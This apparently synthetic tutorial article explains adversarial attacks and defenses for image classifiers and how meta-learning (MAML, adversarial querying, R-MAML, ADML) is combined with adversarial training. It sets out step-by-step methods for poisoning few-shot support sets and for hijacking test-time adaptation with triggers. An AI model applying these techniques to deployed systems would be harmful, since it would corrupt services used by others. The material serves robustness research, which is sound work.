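# Meta-learning for adversarial robustness in neural networks, compared with adversarial training

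## What are adversarial training and meta-learning, and why combine them?

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to fool. At each training step, an attack algorithm alters the inputs to cause mistakes, and the network learns the right answers for the altered inputs. Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a handful of labelled examples. Since 2018 researchers have combined the two methods for two different purposes. Some want a classifier that resists a known kind of attack on new classes for which it has only a few examples. Others want one that adapts within a few training steps when an attacker switches to a new kind of attack. Success at one of these aims is weak evidence of success at the other.

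Much of the evidence comes from image classification, particularly on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as horses, ships and frogs.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values of a photograph by less than one percent, which made GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, assign it to a different class.

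A small classifier can show how an adversarial attack works. Suppose it has three inputs with weights (2, −3, 1). It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. For one example, the total is 0.5, so the output is "yes". An attacker who may change each input by at most 0.1 lowers the first and third inputs by that amount and raises the second, whose weight is negative, by the same amount. This reduces the total by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6, from 0.5 to −0.1, and the output changes to "no".

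Each of the three changes was small, but they all pushed the total in the same direction. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the worst change of size ε moves the total by ε × m × n, so the damage grows with the number of inputs even if ε stays fixed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If each may move by 8/255 of the pixel range, an attacker can shift the output of a linear model by about 96 times the average size of its weights.

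Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around any given input. Later evidence has weakened this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly and found that an image and its adversarial version usually sit in different linear pieces of the network's function, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The attack derived from the linear argument still works.

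Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what it may change, by how much, and when. The usual threat model for CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε = 8/255. This limit is the perturbation budget, and it is called an ℓ∞ (L-infinity) bound because it caps the largest single change. A white-box attacker has full access to the network, while a black-box attacker has to work without its gradients.

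### Two standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, carries the three-input trick over to a deep network. The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the output fits the correct label. Backpropagation then gives the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel. The attacker keeps only the signs of the gradient and moves each pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

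x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its label and θ the network's weights. For a linear model, this single step is the strongest possible attack. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a logistic regression model that classified handwritten 3s and 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the step only approximates the strongest attack, because the gradient at the starting image may not accurately predict the loss farther away.

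Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and looking at the gradient afresh each time:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α along the sign of its gradient.
4. Pull any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget back to the edge.
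5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard choice. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The number of steps matters, though. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated its robustness by about ten points compared with twenty-step PGD.

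### The adversarial training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations that the threat model allows, such as those that change no pixel by more than 8/255. For each image, the inner maximisation finds the perturbation δ in S that gives the current network the highest loss, which is the attacker's problem. E averages these worst-case losses over the data, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that average. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, then takes one ordinary training step on the perturbed images. By Danskin's theorem, such a step improves the whole objective if the inner maximum is exact and the loss is smooth.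 Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss still fell steadily.

If the worst-case loss were small for an image, no allowed perturbation could fool the network on it. PGD only approximates the worst case, so this guarantee depends on the strength of the training attack. Earlier, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an even mix of clean images and FGSM examples. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. But when Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples with a large budget, the network overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. They also found that small networks trained against PGD ended up giving the same answer for every image.

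The promise also covers only perturbations in S, not those with a larger budget or measured in another norm. *Auto-ART (2026)* ran attacks in three norms on ten published CIFAR-10 models and reports worst-case failures that testing in one norm misses.

A widely used variant called TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty on how much the network's predicted probabilities change when PGD perturbs the image, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term encourages clean accuracy (the share of unperturbed images classified correctly). The second pushes the decision boundary away from the data, which should raise robust accuracy (the share of images classified correctly under attack). A weight β on the second term sets the balance between the two.

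### How researchers test a defense

A single attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness, such as a badly chosen step size. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four fixed attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and maximise different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square, tries random square patches of change without using gradients and keeps those that push the model towards a wrong answer. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

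The four attacks can give very different results. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran them on a face-recognition network with a privacy defense, at a budget close to 8/255. The network still classified 88.8% of the faces correctly under Square alone, 0.9% under each of the PGD versions, and none under all four attacks together.

Evaluators worry most about gradient masking. A defense masks gradients when it makes them useless to an attacker but leaves adversarial examples that the attacker can find by other methods. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sorts the causes into three types: operations with no usable gradient, randomness that distorts the gradient, and long chains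 of repeated computation that make it vanish or explode.

*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) points out that a black-box attack succeeding where a white-box attack fails is a warning sign of gradient masking, because an attacker who knows more should do better. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five symptoms researchers usually look for do not cover every case of masking, so a defense that shows none of them may still mask gradients.

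The more demanding test is an adaptive attack, which an evaluator designs with full knowledge of the defense. If the defense contains a step without a useful gradient, the evaluator can substitute a smooth approximation of that step when computing gradients (a technique called BPDA). If the defense builds on an existing network, the evaluator can attack that network and use the resulting adversarial examples against the defense. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, one such defense scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but fell to 64.20% once evaluators added examples crafted on the network it started from.

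RobustBench also excludes models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because such defenses often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model more robust. This rule excludes networks that update their weights during use, and a plain AutoAttack score is weak evidence that such a network is robust.

### What adversarial training costs, and how good it is now

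The first drawback of adversarial training is the compute it requires. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much compute as a normal one. Methods that take a single attack step use less compute but are prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in which the network still resists the one-step attack but loses its defense against PGD, a multi-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half of its runs. With a safeguard added, none of the four runs collapsed, and the method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on a small network, ResNet-18. Only a multi-step method did better in that comparison, and it used several times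 as much compute. *SORA* (2026) adds that many fast methods require a large amount of hidden compute for tuning because they are unstable.

Even the compute-intensive version of adversarial training can make a network less robust if it runs too long. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate and then drops markedly as training continues. To guard against this, researchers commonly attack a held-out set of images after every pass through the training data and keep the version of the network that performs best on them.

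The second drawback is lower clean accuracy. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) made the same comparison across the RobustBench leaderboard. Compared with ordinary networks of matching architecture, the mean loss was 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. More than half of the matches across the whole study use a related architecture because no figure was published for the exact one. With exact matches only, the mean losses are 7.92 and 13.96 points.

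The third drawback is the amount of data required. The strongest CIFAR-10 models train on millions of synthetic images from diffusion models, a type of image generator, and few tasks could supply that much data. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect of generated images on a vision transformer, an architecture that needs especially large amounts of data. Trained on the CIFAR-10 training set alone, it had 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. Adding nine generated images for every real one raised this to 73.8%, and raised clean accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4%. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also uses a diffusion model's internal representations as a training signal, alongside the images, and reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy.

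The table shows adversarial training results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The first four rows come from RobustBench as of April 2026, and the last is the developers' own measurement.

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (ε = 0.031, marginally smaller) | 84.92% | 53.08% | 53.08% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
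| The same network with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | not listed |

Any rival method should therefore be compared with 73.71% robust accuracy, the top entry on the leaderboard, although a self-reported result is slightly higher at 74.97%. MeanSparse, an operator that developers insert into a network after training, scores higher than both on AutoAttack, and Bunzel ranks it first on that basis. But an attack with BPDA reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, which is lower than that of the same network without MeanSparse.

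Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach this result. They do not expect scale alone to improve the method much further. Their fitted curves level off near 90%, and they estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations. Humans also scored about 90% in their small study, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer looked like its original label. Such images therefore account for part of the method's remaining gap to a perfect score.

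### Meta-learning and MAML

None of this helps much when a class has five images. Few-shot learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such cases. An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled examples of each, so a 5-way 1-shot task has five labelled images in all. The model learns from these images, called the support set, and is then tested on a query set of other images from the same classes. During meta-training the model trains on thousands of such tasks, and the final test uses classes that appeared in none of them.

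*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML. MAML uses two loops to find starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few gradient steps.

The inner loop is ordinary learning on one task. It begins at the shared starting weights θ, computes the loss on the support set, and takes a step of size α downhill to get weights θ′ for that task:

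θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ)

The outer loop computes the loss of each task's adapted weights θ′ on that task's query set, sums these losses over a batch of tasks, and updates the starting weights θ to reduce the sum. It then discards the adapted weights and starts the next batch from the updated θ.

A simple example of one inner step uses a model with a single weight θ and a task with loss (θ − 1)², which is zero at θ = 1. At the starting point θ = 0, the loss is 1 and its slope is 2(0 − 1) = −2. A gradient step with learning rate 0.25 gives θ′ = 0 − 0.25 × (−2) = 0.5, which reduces the loss to 0.25.

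The outer loop uses the slope of the loss after the inner step with respect to the weight before it. Suppose the query set gives the same loss function. For any starting θ, the step leads to 0.5θ + 0.5, so the loss afterwards is 0.25(θ − 1)², and its slope at θ = 0 is −0.5. Computing this slope means differentiating through the inner step, which for a real network involves second derivatives and an extra backward pass. A shortcut called first-order MAML ignores how the adapted weight depends on the starting weight and uses the slope at the adapted weight, here 2(0.5 − 1) = −1, which has the same direction but a different size. Finn and colleagues found that the shortcut barely reduced accuracy and made the network computation about a third faster.

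Finn and colleagues tested MAML on MiniImagenet, a few-shot benchmark of everyday photographs. In 5-way tasks with classes new to the model, it reached 48.7% accuracy with one example per class and 63.1% with five. Fine-tuning a conventionally trained network gave 28.9% and 49.8%. A simpler experiment with sine waves shows where the difference comes from. Networks had to learn waves of varying height and phase from a few points each. Pretraining on all the waves gave one network conflicting outputs for the same input, and it could not fit a new wave from so few points. The MAML network could, and when all its points lay in one half of the input range, it still predicted the other half roughly correctly.

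### The two hopes

Finn and colleagues describe MAML as a search for weights where a small change has a large effect on the loss for a new task. Adversarial training looks for a network whose loss changes little when its input changes slightly. These aims are compatible because one concerns weights and the other inputs. But MAML's objective includes no attacker, so meta-training on clean images gives no reason to expect robustness.

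Their structures also fit together, because each method nests one optimisation inside another. The inner loop searches for a harmful input in adversarial training and for good weights in MAML. The attack can go inside either of MAML's loops; adversarial querying, an early method of this kind, perturbs only the query images. Combining the methods multiplies their computation, because every attack step requires its own pass through the network.

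The first reason to combine the two methods is the hope of robustness when data are scarce. Adversarial training needs enormous numbers of images for its best results, and nobody has that many for a rare disease or a new product. Such applications often have plenty of data on related classes, though. If meta-training on those classes under attack produces starting weights that stay robust after a few training steps on new classes, five images might be enough. The attack is the same for the related classes and the new ones.

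The second hope is that meta-learning will help networks adapt quickly when attacks change. An adversarially trained network's defense is fixed at the end of training and targets the perturbations its developers anticipated. If a different kind appears, they can retrain the network, but each iteration takes nine times as much computation as in normal training. Meta-learning could instead treat each kind of attack as a separate task. The network would encounter many of them during meta-training and then adjust to an unfamiliar one in a few gradient steps, provided that the defender notices the new attack and can obtain some labelled examples in time.

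## What must the model adapt to, and what may the attacker do?

MAML works with any collection of tasks, so researchers who apply it to robustness first have to decide what a task is. They have used three definitions, so two papers on robust meta-learning may address unrelated problems.

In one line of work, a task is a set of new classes, and the attack is the same kind used in meta-training. Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) took this approach in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, which introduced adversarial querying.

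Other researchers keep the classes fixed and treat each attack as a task, so the support set holds correctly labelled images that a new attack has altered.

A task can also be an entire training run. Meta-learning then produces a tool for training other networks, such as a learned rule for generating perturbations. A network trained with this tool does not adapt once it is in use, so the usual threat model for adversarial training applies unchanged, and AutoAttack is a suitable test.

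A "new attack" can be a new algorithm for finding perturbations or a change in which perturbations are allowed. A new algorithm at the same budget succeeds only where training has failed to protect the network against perturbations it was meant to resist. A larger budget, a different norm or a different type of change, such as rotating the image, lets the attacker use perturbations that the network was not trained to resist. A model that adapts from FGSM to PGD at the same budget gains robustness that ordinary PGD training already aims to provide.

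### Worst case and average case

For new classes, Goldblum and colleagues start from the adversarial training objective and change one term:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(A(θ, D), x + δ, y) ]

D is the support set of a task, and A(θ, D) denotes the weights the model reaches by adapting to D from the starting weights θ. With one step of MAML, A(θ, D) is θ − α∇L(θ), where L is the loss on D. The pair (x, y) is a query image and its label, and E averages over tasks and query images. Ordinary adversarial training uses θ where this formula has A(θ, D). The attacker still picks the worst perturbation in the budget for each image, and does so after the model has adapted.

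For new attacks, the natural MAML objective has a different shape. Let a₁ to a_M be a list of attacks, and let Dⱼ be a support set of correctly labelled images altered by attack aⱼ:

min over θ of (1/M) Σⱼ E [ L(A(θ, Dⱼ), aⱼ(x), y) ]

Each attack on the list may search for the worst perturbation of its own kind, but the objective averages over the attacks, weighting them equally regardless of how much damage each one does.

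Suppose a model classifies 60% of images correctly under each of nine attacks and 0% under a tenth. Its average accuracy is (9 × 60 + 0)/10 = 54%, but an attacker who can choose among the ten will use the tenth and reduce accuracy to 0%. If further training raised accuracy under the other nine attacks to 65%, the average would rise to 58.5%, but accuracy against this attacker would still be 0%.

Reporting accuracy under the most damaging attack on the list fixes part of the problem, but it can still overstate robustness because an attacker may pick a different attack for each image. Suppose that, out of ten images, one attack fools the model on images 1 to 5 and another on images 6 to 10. Accuracy is 50% under each attack, so the average and the minimum are both 50%, but an attacker who matches the attack to the image reduces accuracy to 0%. AutoAttack's stricter scoring rule avoids this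 overstatement. A score computed this way still covers only the attacks on the list, whereas the maximum in the new-class objective, which PGD approximates, is taken over every perturbation in the budget.

An average over tasks also assumes that the attack stays the same after the model adapts, because in the new-attack objective the support set Dⱼ and the test image aⱼ(x) always come from the same attack. Suppose a model scores 60% on whichever attack it has just adapted to and 20% on all the others. Its measured accuracy will be 60% if the evaluation always supplies matching examples, but only 20% against an attacker who waits for the model to adapt and then switches attacks.

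### Choices in the threat model

The attacker's perturbation budget varies considerably between papers. Goldblum and colleagues allow 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced R-MAML, uses 2/255 on MiniImagenet but 8/255 on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot benchmark made from CIFAR-100 images. *Adversarial Meta-Learning* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ADML, the earliest of these defenses, lists budgets of 2 and 0.2 and uses FGSM, a weaker test than PGD.

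An attacker's knowledge is harder to specify when the model adapts, because the model has two sets of weights, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. A company might download public starting weights and fine-tune them on its own private images. An attacker who has only the public weights must guess at the finished classifier. Goldblum and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who can compute gradients on the fine-tuned model. One of their networks kept 59.7% accuracy on 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks when the attack images came from another network, but 44.8% under a direct white-box attack. Keeping the fine-tuning images (the support set) secret may protect the model less than it seems to, because several few-shot methods retrain only the last layer, so someone with the public weights already has almost the whole network.

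*Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) assumes an attacker between these extremes, who has the starting weights but does not know the defender's adaptation method.

The order in which the attacker and defender act matters as much as what the attacker knows. An attacker who perturbs test images after the model has adapted can respond to whatever it has learned. The attacker can also act earlier and tamper with the images the model will learn from, which is a form of data poisoning. Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, and Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, study such attacks. The model then adapts after the attacker has acted, but an attacker who knows how it adapts can plan for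 this.

Finally, settings differ in whether the defender receives labelled examples of the attack. A model that adapts to new classes needs only clean images of those classes, but one that adapts to a new attack can't update its weights until someone has found and labelled images altered by that attack.

The table sets out these choices. All budgets use the ℓ∞ norm, except in the row for the general scheme.

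| Work | New at test time | What the attacker alters | Budget ε | What the attacker knows | Last move | Labelled attack examples for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues (adversarial training) | Nothing | Test images | 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | Everything | Attacker | None |
| Yin and colleagues (ADML) | Classes | Support images, test images or both | 2 and 0.2, as listed | Gradients, for one step | Attacker, if test images change | Yes, when support images change |
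| Goldblum and colleagues (adversarial querying) | Classes | Test images | 8/255 | Everything, including adapted weights | Attacker | None |
| Wang and colleagues (R-MAML) | Classes | Test images | 2/255 on MiniImagenet, 8/255 on CIFAR-FS | Everything, including adapted weights | Attacker | None |
| Adaptation to new attacks (general scheme) | Attack | Test images | Varies | Varies | Defender, until the attack changes again | Required |
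| Xu and colleagues (poisoning) | Classes | Up to 10 of 25 support images | 8/255 on MiniImagenet | Starting weights and adaptation method | Defender | None |
| Oldewage and colleagues (poisoning) | Classes | 20% of support images in the main test | About 13/255 in the main test | Starting weights and adaptation method | Defender | None |
| Nguyen and Nguyen (poisoning) | Image quality | The attacker's own inputs to a shared service | 16/255 | Starting weights only | Defender | None |

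### Why scores at different budgets do not compare

An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each pixel value by four times as much as one with a budget of 2/255. Wang and colleagues attacked their networks at budgets from 0 to 10/255, and accuracy fell as the budget grew.

Two groups have tested adversarial querying with MAML on 5-way 1-shot MiniImagenet tasks, and their scores are far apart. Goldblum and colleagues report 21.4% clean accuracy and 17.9% robust accuracy against a twenty-step PGD attack at 8/255. Wang and colleagues report 29.6% and 24.9% with a ten-step attack at 2/255. The method was the same in both tests, but robust accuracy was seven points higher with the smaller budget and fewer attack steps.

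This gap can make comparisons misleading. The best version of R-MAML reached 26.8% robust accuracy at 2/255, which is almost nine points above the 17.9% that Goldblum and colleagues published but only 1.9 points above adversarial querying under the same conditions.

These numbers should also be compared with chance. A classifier that always names the same class scores 20% on a balanced 5-way task, and no perturbation can lower its score. Under attack, adversarially queried MAML scored slightly below that baseline at 8/255 and about five points above it at 2/255. A robust accuracy therefore means little without its ε, its attack and the score for guessing.

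### Attacks on the support set

An attacker can alter the support set once and damage every later prediction, including those on clean images, whereas an attacker who alters test images has to do so every time. Few-shot learning makes altering the support set unusually effective because each example has so much influence on the model.

Suppose a model has a single weight, and one gradient step moves it halfway towards the average of n support points. If an attacker shifts one point by a distance d, the average changes by d/n and the adapted weight by d/(2n). The weight therefore changes by d/10 with five support points, and by d/100,000 with 50,000 points, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

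Xu and colleagues turned this weakness into an attack on MAML. They assume that the attacker knows the starting weights and the adaptation method but has not seen the test images. The clean support images stand in for the test images, and the attack runs as follows:

1. Choose some of the support images to alter.
2. Let the model adapt to the support set, including the altered images.
3. Compute the adapted model's loss on the original, clean support images.
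4. Trace that loss back through the adaptation steps to get its gradient with respect to each altered pixel.
5. Move the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, keep them within the budget, and return to step 2.

Step 4 needs higher-order derivatives for the same reason that MAML's outer loop does. The attacker must also choose which images to attack. A 5-way 5-shot task has 25 support images, and there are more than three million ways to pick ten of them. Xu and colleagues instead pick one image at a time, trying each remaining image together with those already chosen and keeping the one that does the most damage. This takes 205 trials for ten images, though it may miss the best combination.

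They tested the attack on MiniImagenet with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. The table gives the average accuracy on clean test images after MAML adapted to the altered support set for one, five or ten steps.

| Support images altered (of 25) | One step | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 55.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 44.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 33.0% | 40.6% |
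| 10 | 16.2% | 20.4% | 22.8% |
| 10, with random noise | 62.2% | 64.1% | 65.4% |

Altering a single image lowered accuracy by 9 to 15 points. With ten altered images, the model did no better than a network fine-tuned from random weights (23.4% to 27.5%), so the attack had removed the benefit of meta-training. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The clean figures are a little high because Xu and colleagues kept only tasks on which MAML had exceeded 55% accuracy, since they saw no point in attacking a model that had already failed.

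More adaptation steps made MAML somewhat harder to poison on these photographs. The pattern was less regular on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Altering ten Omniglot images with a much larger budget, 0.3 of the pixel range, cut accuracy from at least 99% to between 61% and 64%.

Xu and colleagues also tried to make the model fail on one chosen class. When they altered all five support images of the class, the adapted MAML network recognised only about 10% of that class's test images. They could also lower accuracy on one class, such as cats, by altering the support images of another, such as dogs. This second attack worked best when MAML took a single adaptation step.

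How a model adapts affects how such damage spreads. Prototypical Networks average the features of each class's support images and assign a test image to the class with the nearest average. Altered dog images therefore move the dog average but not the cat average. Xu and colleagues found that direct attacks on a class hurt these networks badly, while attacks that altered another class's images had hardly any effect. SNAIL, a sequence model, takes in all the labelled examples along with the test image, so any support image can influence any prediction. It was vulnerable to both kinds of attack. Attacks on overall accuracy succeeded against both designs.

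The poisoned images all keep their correct labels. A person checking the support set would see a dog labelled "dog", and the perturbation might be too small to notice.

### How much the attacker needs to know

Oldewage and colleagues studied Simple CNAPs, in which a second network takes in the support set and outputs adjustments to the classifier, without gradient steps. Their attack also differentiates through adaptation, but it raises the loss on query images that the attacker collected. They measured the damage on other query images. Their tasks can have hundreds of support images, and in the main experiment they altered 20% of those in each class, changing each pixel by at most 5% of the pixel range.

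When the attacker had full knowledge of the model and designed the support-set images jointly, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 13.5% on CIFAR-10 tasks and from 52.2% to 14.8% on ImageNet tasks. It fell less on handwritten digits, which are simpler images, from 90.3% to 68.9%. For comparison, Oldewage and colleagues tried a "swap" attack, which put ordinary adversarial examples in the support set, each designed only to fool the already adapted classifier. This was much less effective, reducing accuracy to 51.8% on CIFAR-10 and 42.8% on ImageNet.

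The joint attack lost its advantage over the swap attack when the attacker crafted the poisoned images on a different network from the target. Oldewage and colleagues tested this by crafting images on one model and using them on another with a different feature extractor, altering half the support set of CIFAR-100 tasks. The joint attack reduced accuracy to 3.6% on the original model, but only from 40.1% to 28.9% on the other. The swap attack was about as effective on the second model, reducing accuracy to 29.9%. They tried four remedies, including randomly switching off parts of the network while crafting the images and relabelling the support set to match the target model's predictions. Relabelling strengthened both attacks, but none of the remedies gave the joint attack a significant lead.

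These transfer tests used a budget of 0.3 of the pixel range, almost ten times the usual 8/255, though Oldewage and colleagues call such changes mostly imperceptible. On ImageNet tasks, with a third of the 0.3 budget, the joint attack lowered the second model's accuracy by only four points and the swap attack lowered it by ten. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives real protection against the strongest poisoning attacks, but less against the swap attack, which takes less computation. It does not help anyone who builds on a public model.

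### Attacks on test-time adaptation

Some deployed models adapt continuously without labels, which is called test-time adaptation. The network updates itself on each batch of incoming images, for example by adjusting its weights to make its predictions more confident. Developers use test-time adaptation to cope with changes such as fog or a worn camera lens. If customers share such a service, their images end up in the same batch, and one customer's inputs can affect another's results.

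Nguyen and Nguyen built an attack for this setting. The attacker knows only the public starting weights and cannot see or change anyone else's submissions. The attacker wants the service to assign a chosen label to any image that carries a trigger, such as a small patch, and to classify all other images normally. The trigger could be a sticker on a physical object that a victim's camera photographs. The attacker steers the update by submitting inputs altered by up to 16/255.

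In Nguyen and Nguyen's method, the attacker uses meta-learning. The attacker repeatedly splits its images at random into mock victims with the trigger, mock bystanders and images to perturb, and trains perturbations that work across all these splits. One loss rewards success on the victims, and another penalises changes in the predictions for bystanders. The two losses conflicted in 99.9% of training steps. On one set of tests, the attack's success rate was 37.7% when the losses were simply added and 91.0% under a rule that gives priority to the attack.

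On CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with simulated fog, blur and similar defects, between 79% and 96% of triggered images received the attacker's label, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method. Without the attack, fewer than 4% did. On the corresponding version of ImageNet, the rate was between 88% and 97%. The overall distribution of predicted labels stayed close to normal, and an operator without true labels has little else to monitor.

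Nguyen and Nguyen then tried three existing safeguards. Discarding images on which the model is unsure did not help, because the attacker's images produced more confident predictions than ordinary ones. Replacing batch averages with medians, which are less sensitive to outliers, left the attack's success rate at about 80%. The median gives an attacker poor gradients, but the attacker avoids this problem by crafting the images on the original public model. Averaging the weights over time worked best, cutting the success rate to about 13%, but the rate rose to about 41% when the attacker added blurred, cropped and flipped versions of the images.

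### Which defenses cover poisoned data

Of the defenses in the table of threat models, only ADML was tested with attacked images in the support set. On 1-shot MiniImagenet tasks at the larger budget, Yin and colleagues found that ordinary MAML scored 48.5% with clean images and about 29% when either the support set or the test set consisted of FGSM images. ADML scored 48.0% with clean images and did clearly better than MAML under attack, scoring 43.0% or 40.1% depending on which set they attacked. But FGSM makes each image separately, much as the swap attack does, and these experiments did not include attacks on ADML with images designed jointly to corrupt its adaptation.

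Adversarial querying and R-MAML assume a clean support set. Goldblum and colleagues also tried perturbing the support images during training, which doubles the number of attacks to compute, and saw no improvement on 5-shot tasks. But they measured resistance to altered test images, so their result doesn't show whether such training would help against poisoning. It might, and so might adversarial querying alone, because poisoned images work by moving features, and a robust feature extractor limits how far a small change in an image can move its features.

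*Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (2021) takes up poisoned support sets directly and describes the literature on them as limited.

Models that adapt to new attacks are in principle the most exposed, because their support sets must contain images the attacker made. An attacker who knows this can submit images designed to distort the next update, even if those images fool nobody when they arrive. Labeling the images correctly would not make them safe. A defender could make its own examples of the new attack from trusted images, but would first have to learn how the attack works.

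## How is a few-shot classifier trained to resist attack on new classes?

Few-shot classifiers with ordinary training fail completely even when the support set is clean and an attacker can alter only the test images. Goldblum and colleagues attacked three such classifiers on 5-way 5-shot MiniImagenet tasks, using twenty steps of PGD at 8/255. Before the attack, Prototypical Networks classified 70.2% of the test images correctly, R2-D2 73.0% and MetaOptNet 78.1%. Under attack, all three scored 0.00%, while guessing would have given 20%. The result was the same on CIFAR-FS, and on both datasets with one example per class.

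When new classes arrive, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet keep the feature extractor (all of the network except its last layer) fixed and fit only a new last layer to the support images. R2-D2 does this with ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights and has an exact solution. MetaOptNet uses a support vector machine, which puts the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. This margin is a distance between features, and a change too small to see in the pixels can move the features of an undefended network much farther than that, so a wide margin does not guarantee protection against small perturbations.

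A few-shot classifier of photographs has to gain its robustness during meta-training, because a support set of 25 images is far too small to teach a network robustness that it lacks. Goldblum and colleagues tested adversarial adaptation alone by meta-training MAML as usual, then fine-tuning it on support images altered by a seven-step PGD attack. On 5-shot MiniImagenet tasks, robust accuracy rose from 0.03% to 1.55%, while clean accuracy fell from 60.3% to 32.5%. With one example per class, robust accuracy reached only 0.20%. The same treatment raised 5-shot robust accuracy from 82.3% to 87.9% on Omniglot, whose handwritten characters are much easier to classify.

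### ADML: attacked images in both loops

The simplest way to add an attack to MAML is to mix clean and attacked images in both the support set and the query set, then train as usual. Yin and colleagues used this as a baseline, which they called MAML-AD. Their own method, ADML, keeps the two kinds of image apart and crosses them between the loops. For each task in a batch, it works as follows:

1. Make an FGSM version of every support image.
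2. Starting from the shared weights θ, adapt to the attacked support images to get weights θ_adv. Separately, adapt from θ to the clean support images to get θ_clean.
3. Make an FGSM version of every query image.
4. Compute the loss of θ_adv on the clean query images and the loss of θ_clean on the attacked ones.

The outer loop then updates θ to reduce both losses, summed over the batch:

min over θ of Σ L(θ_adv, clean query) and min over θ of Σ L(θ_clean, attacked query)

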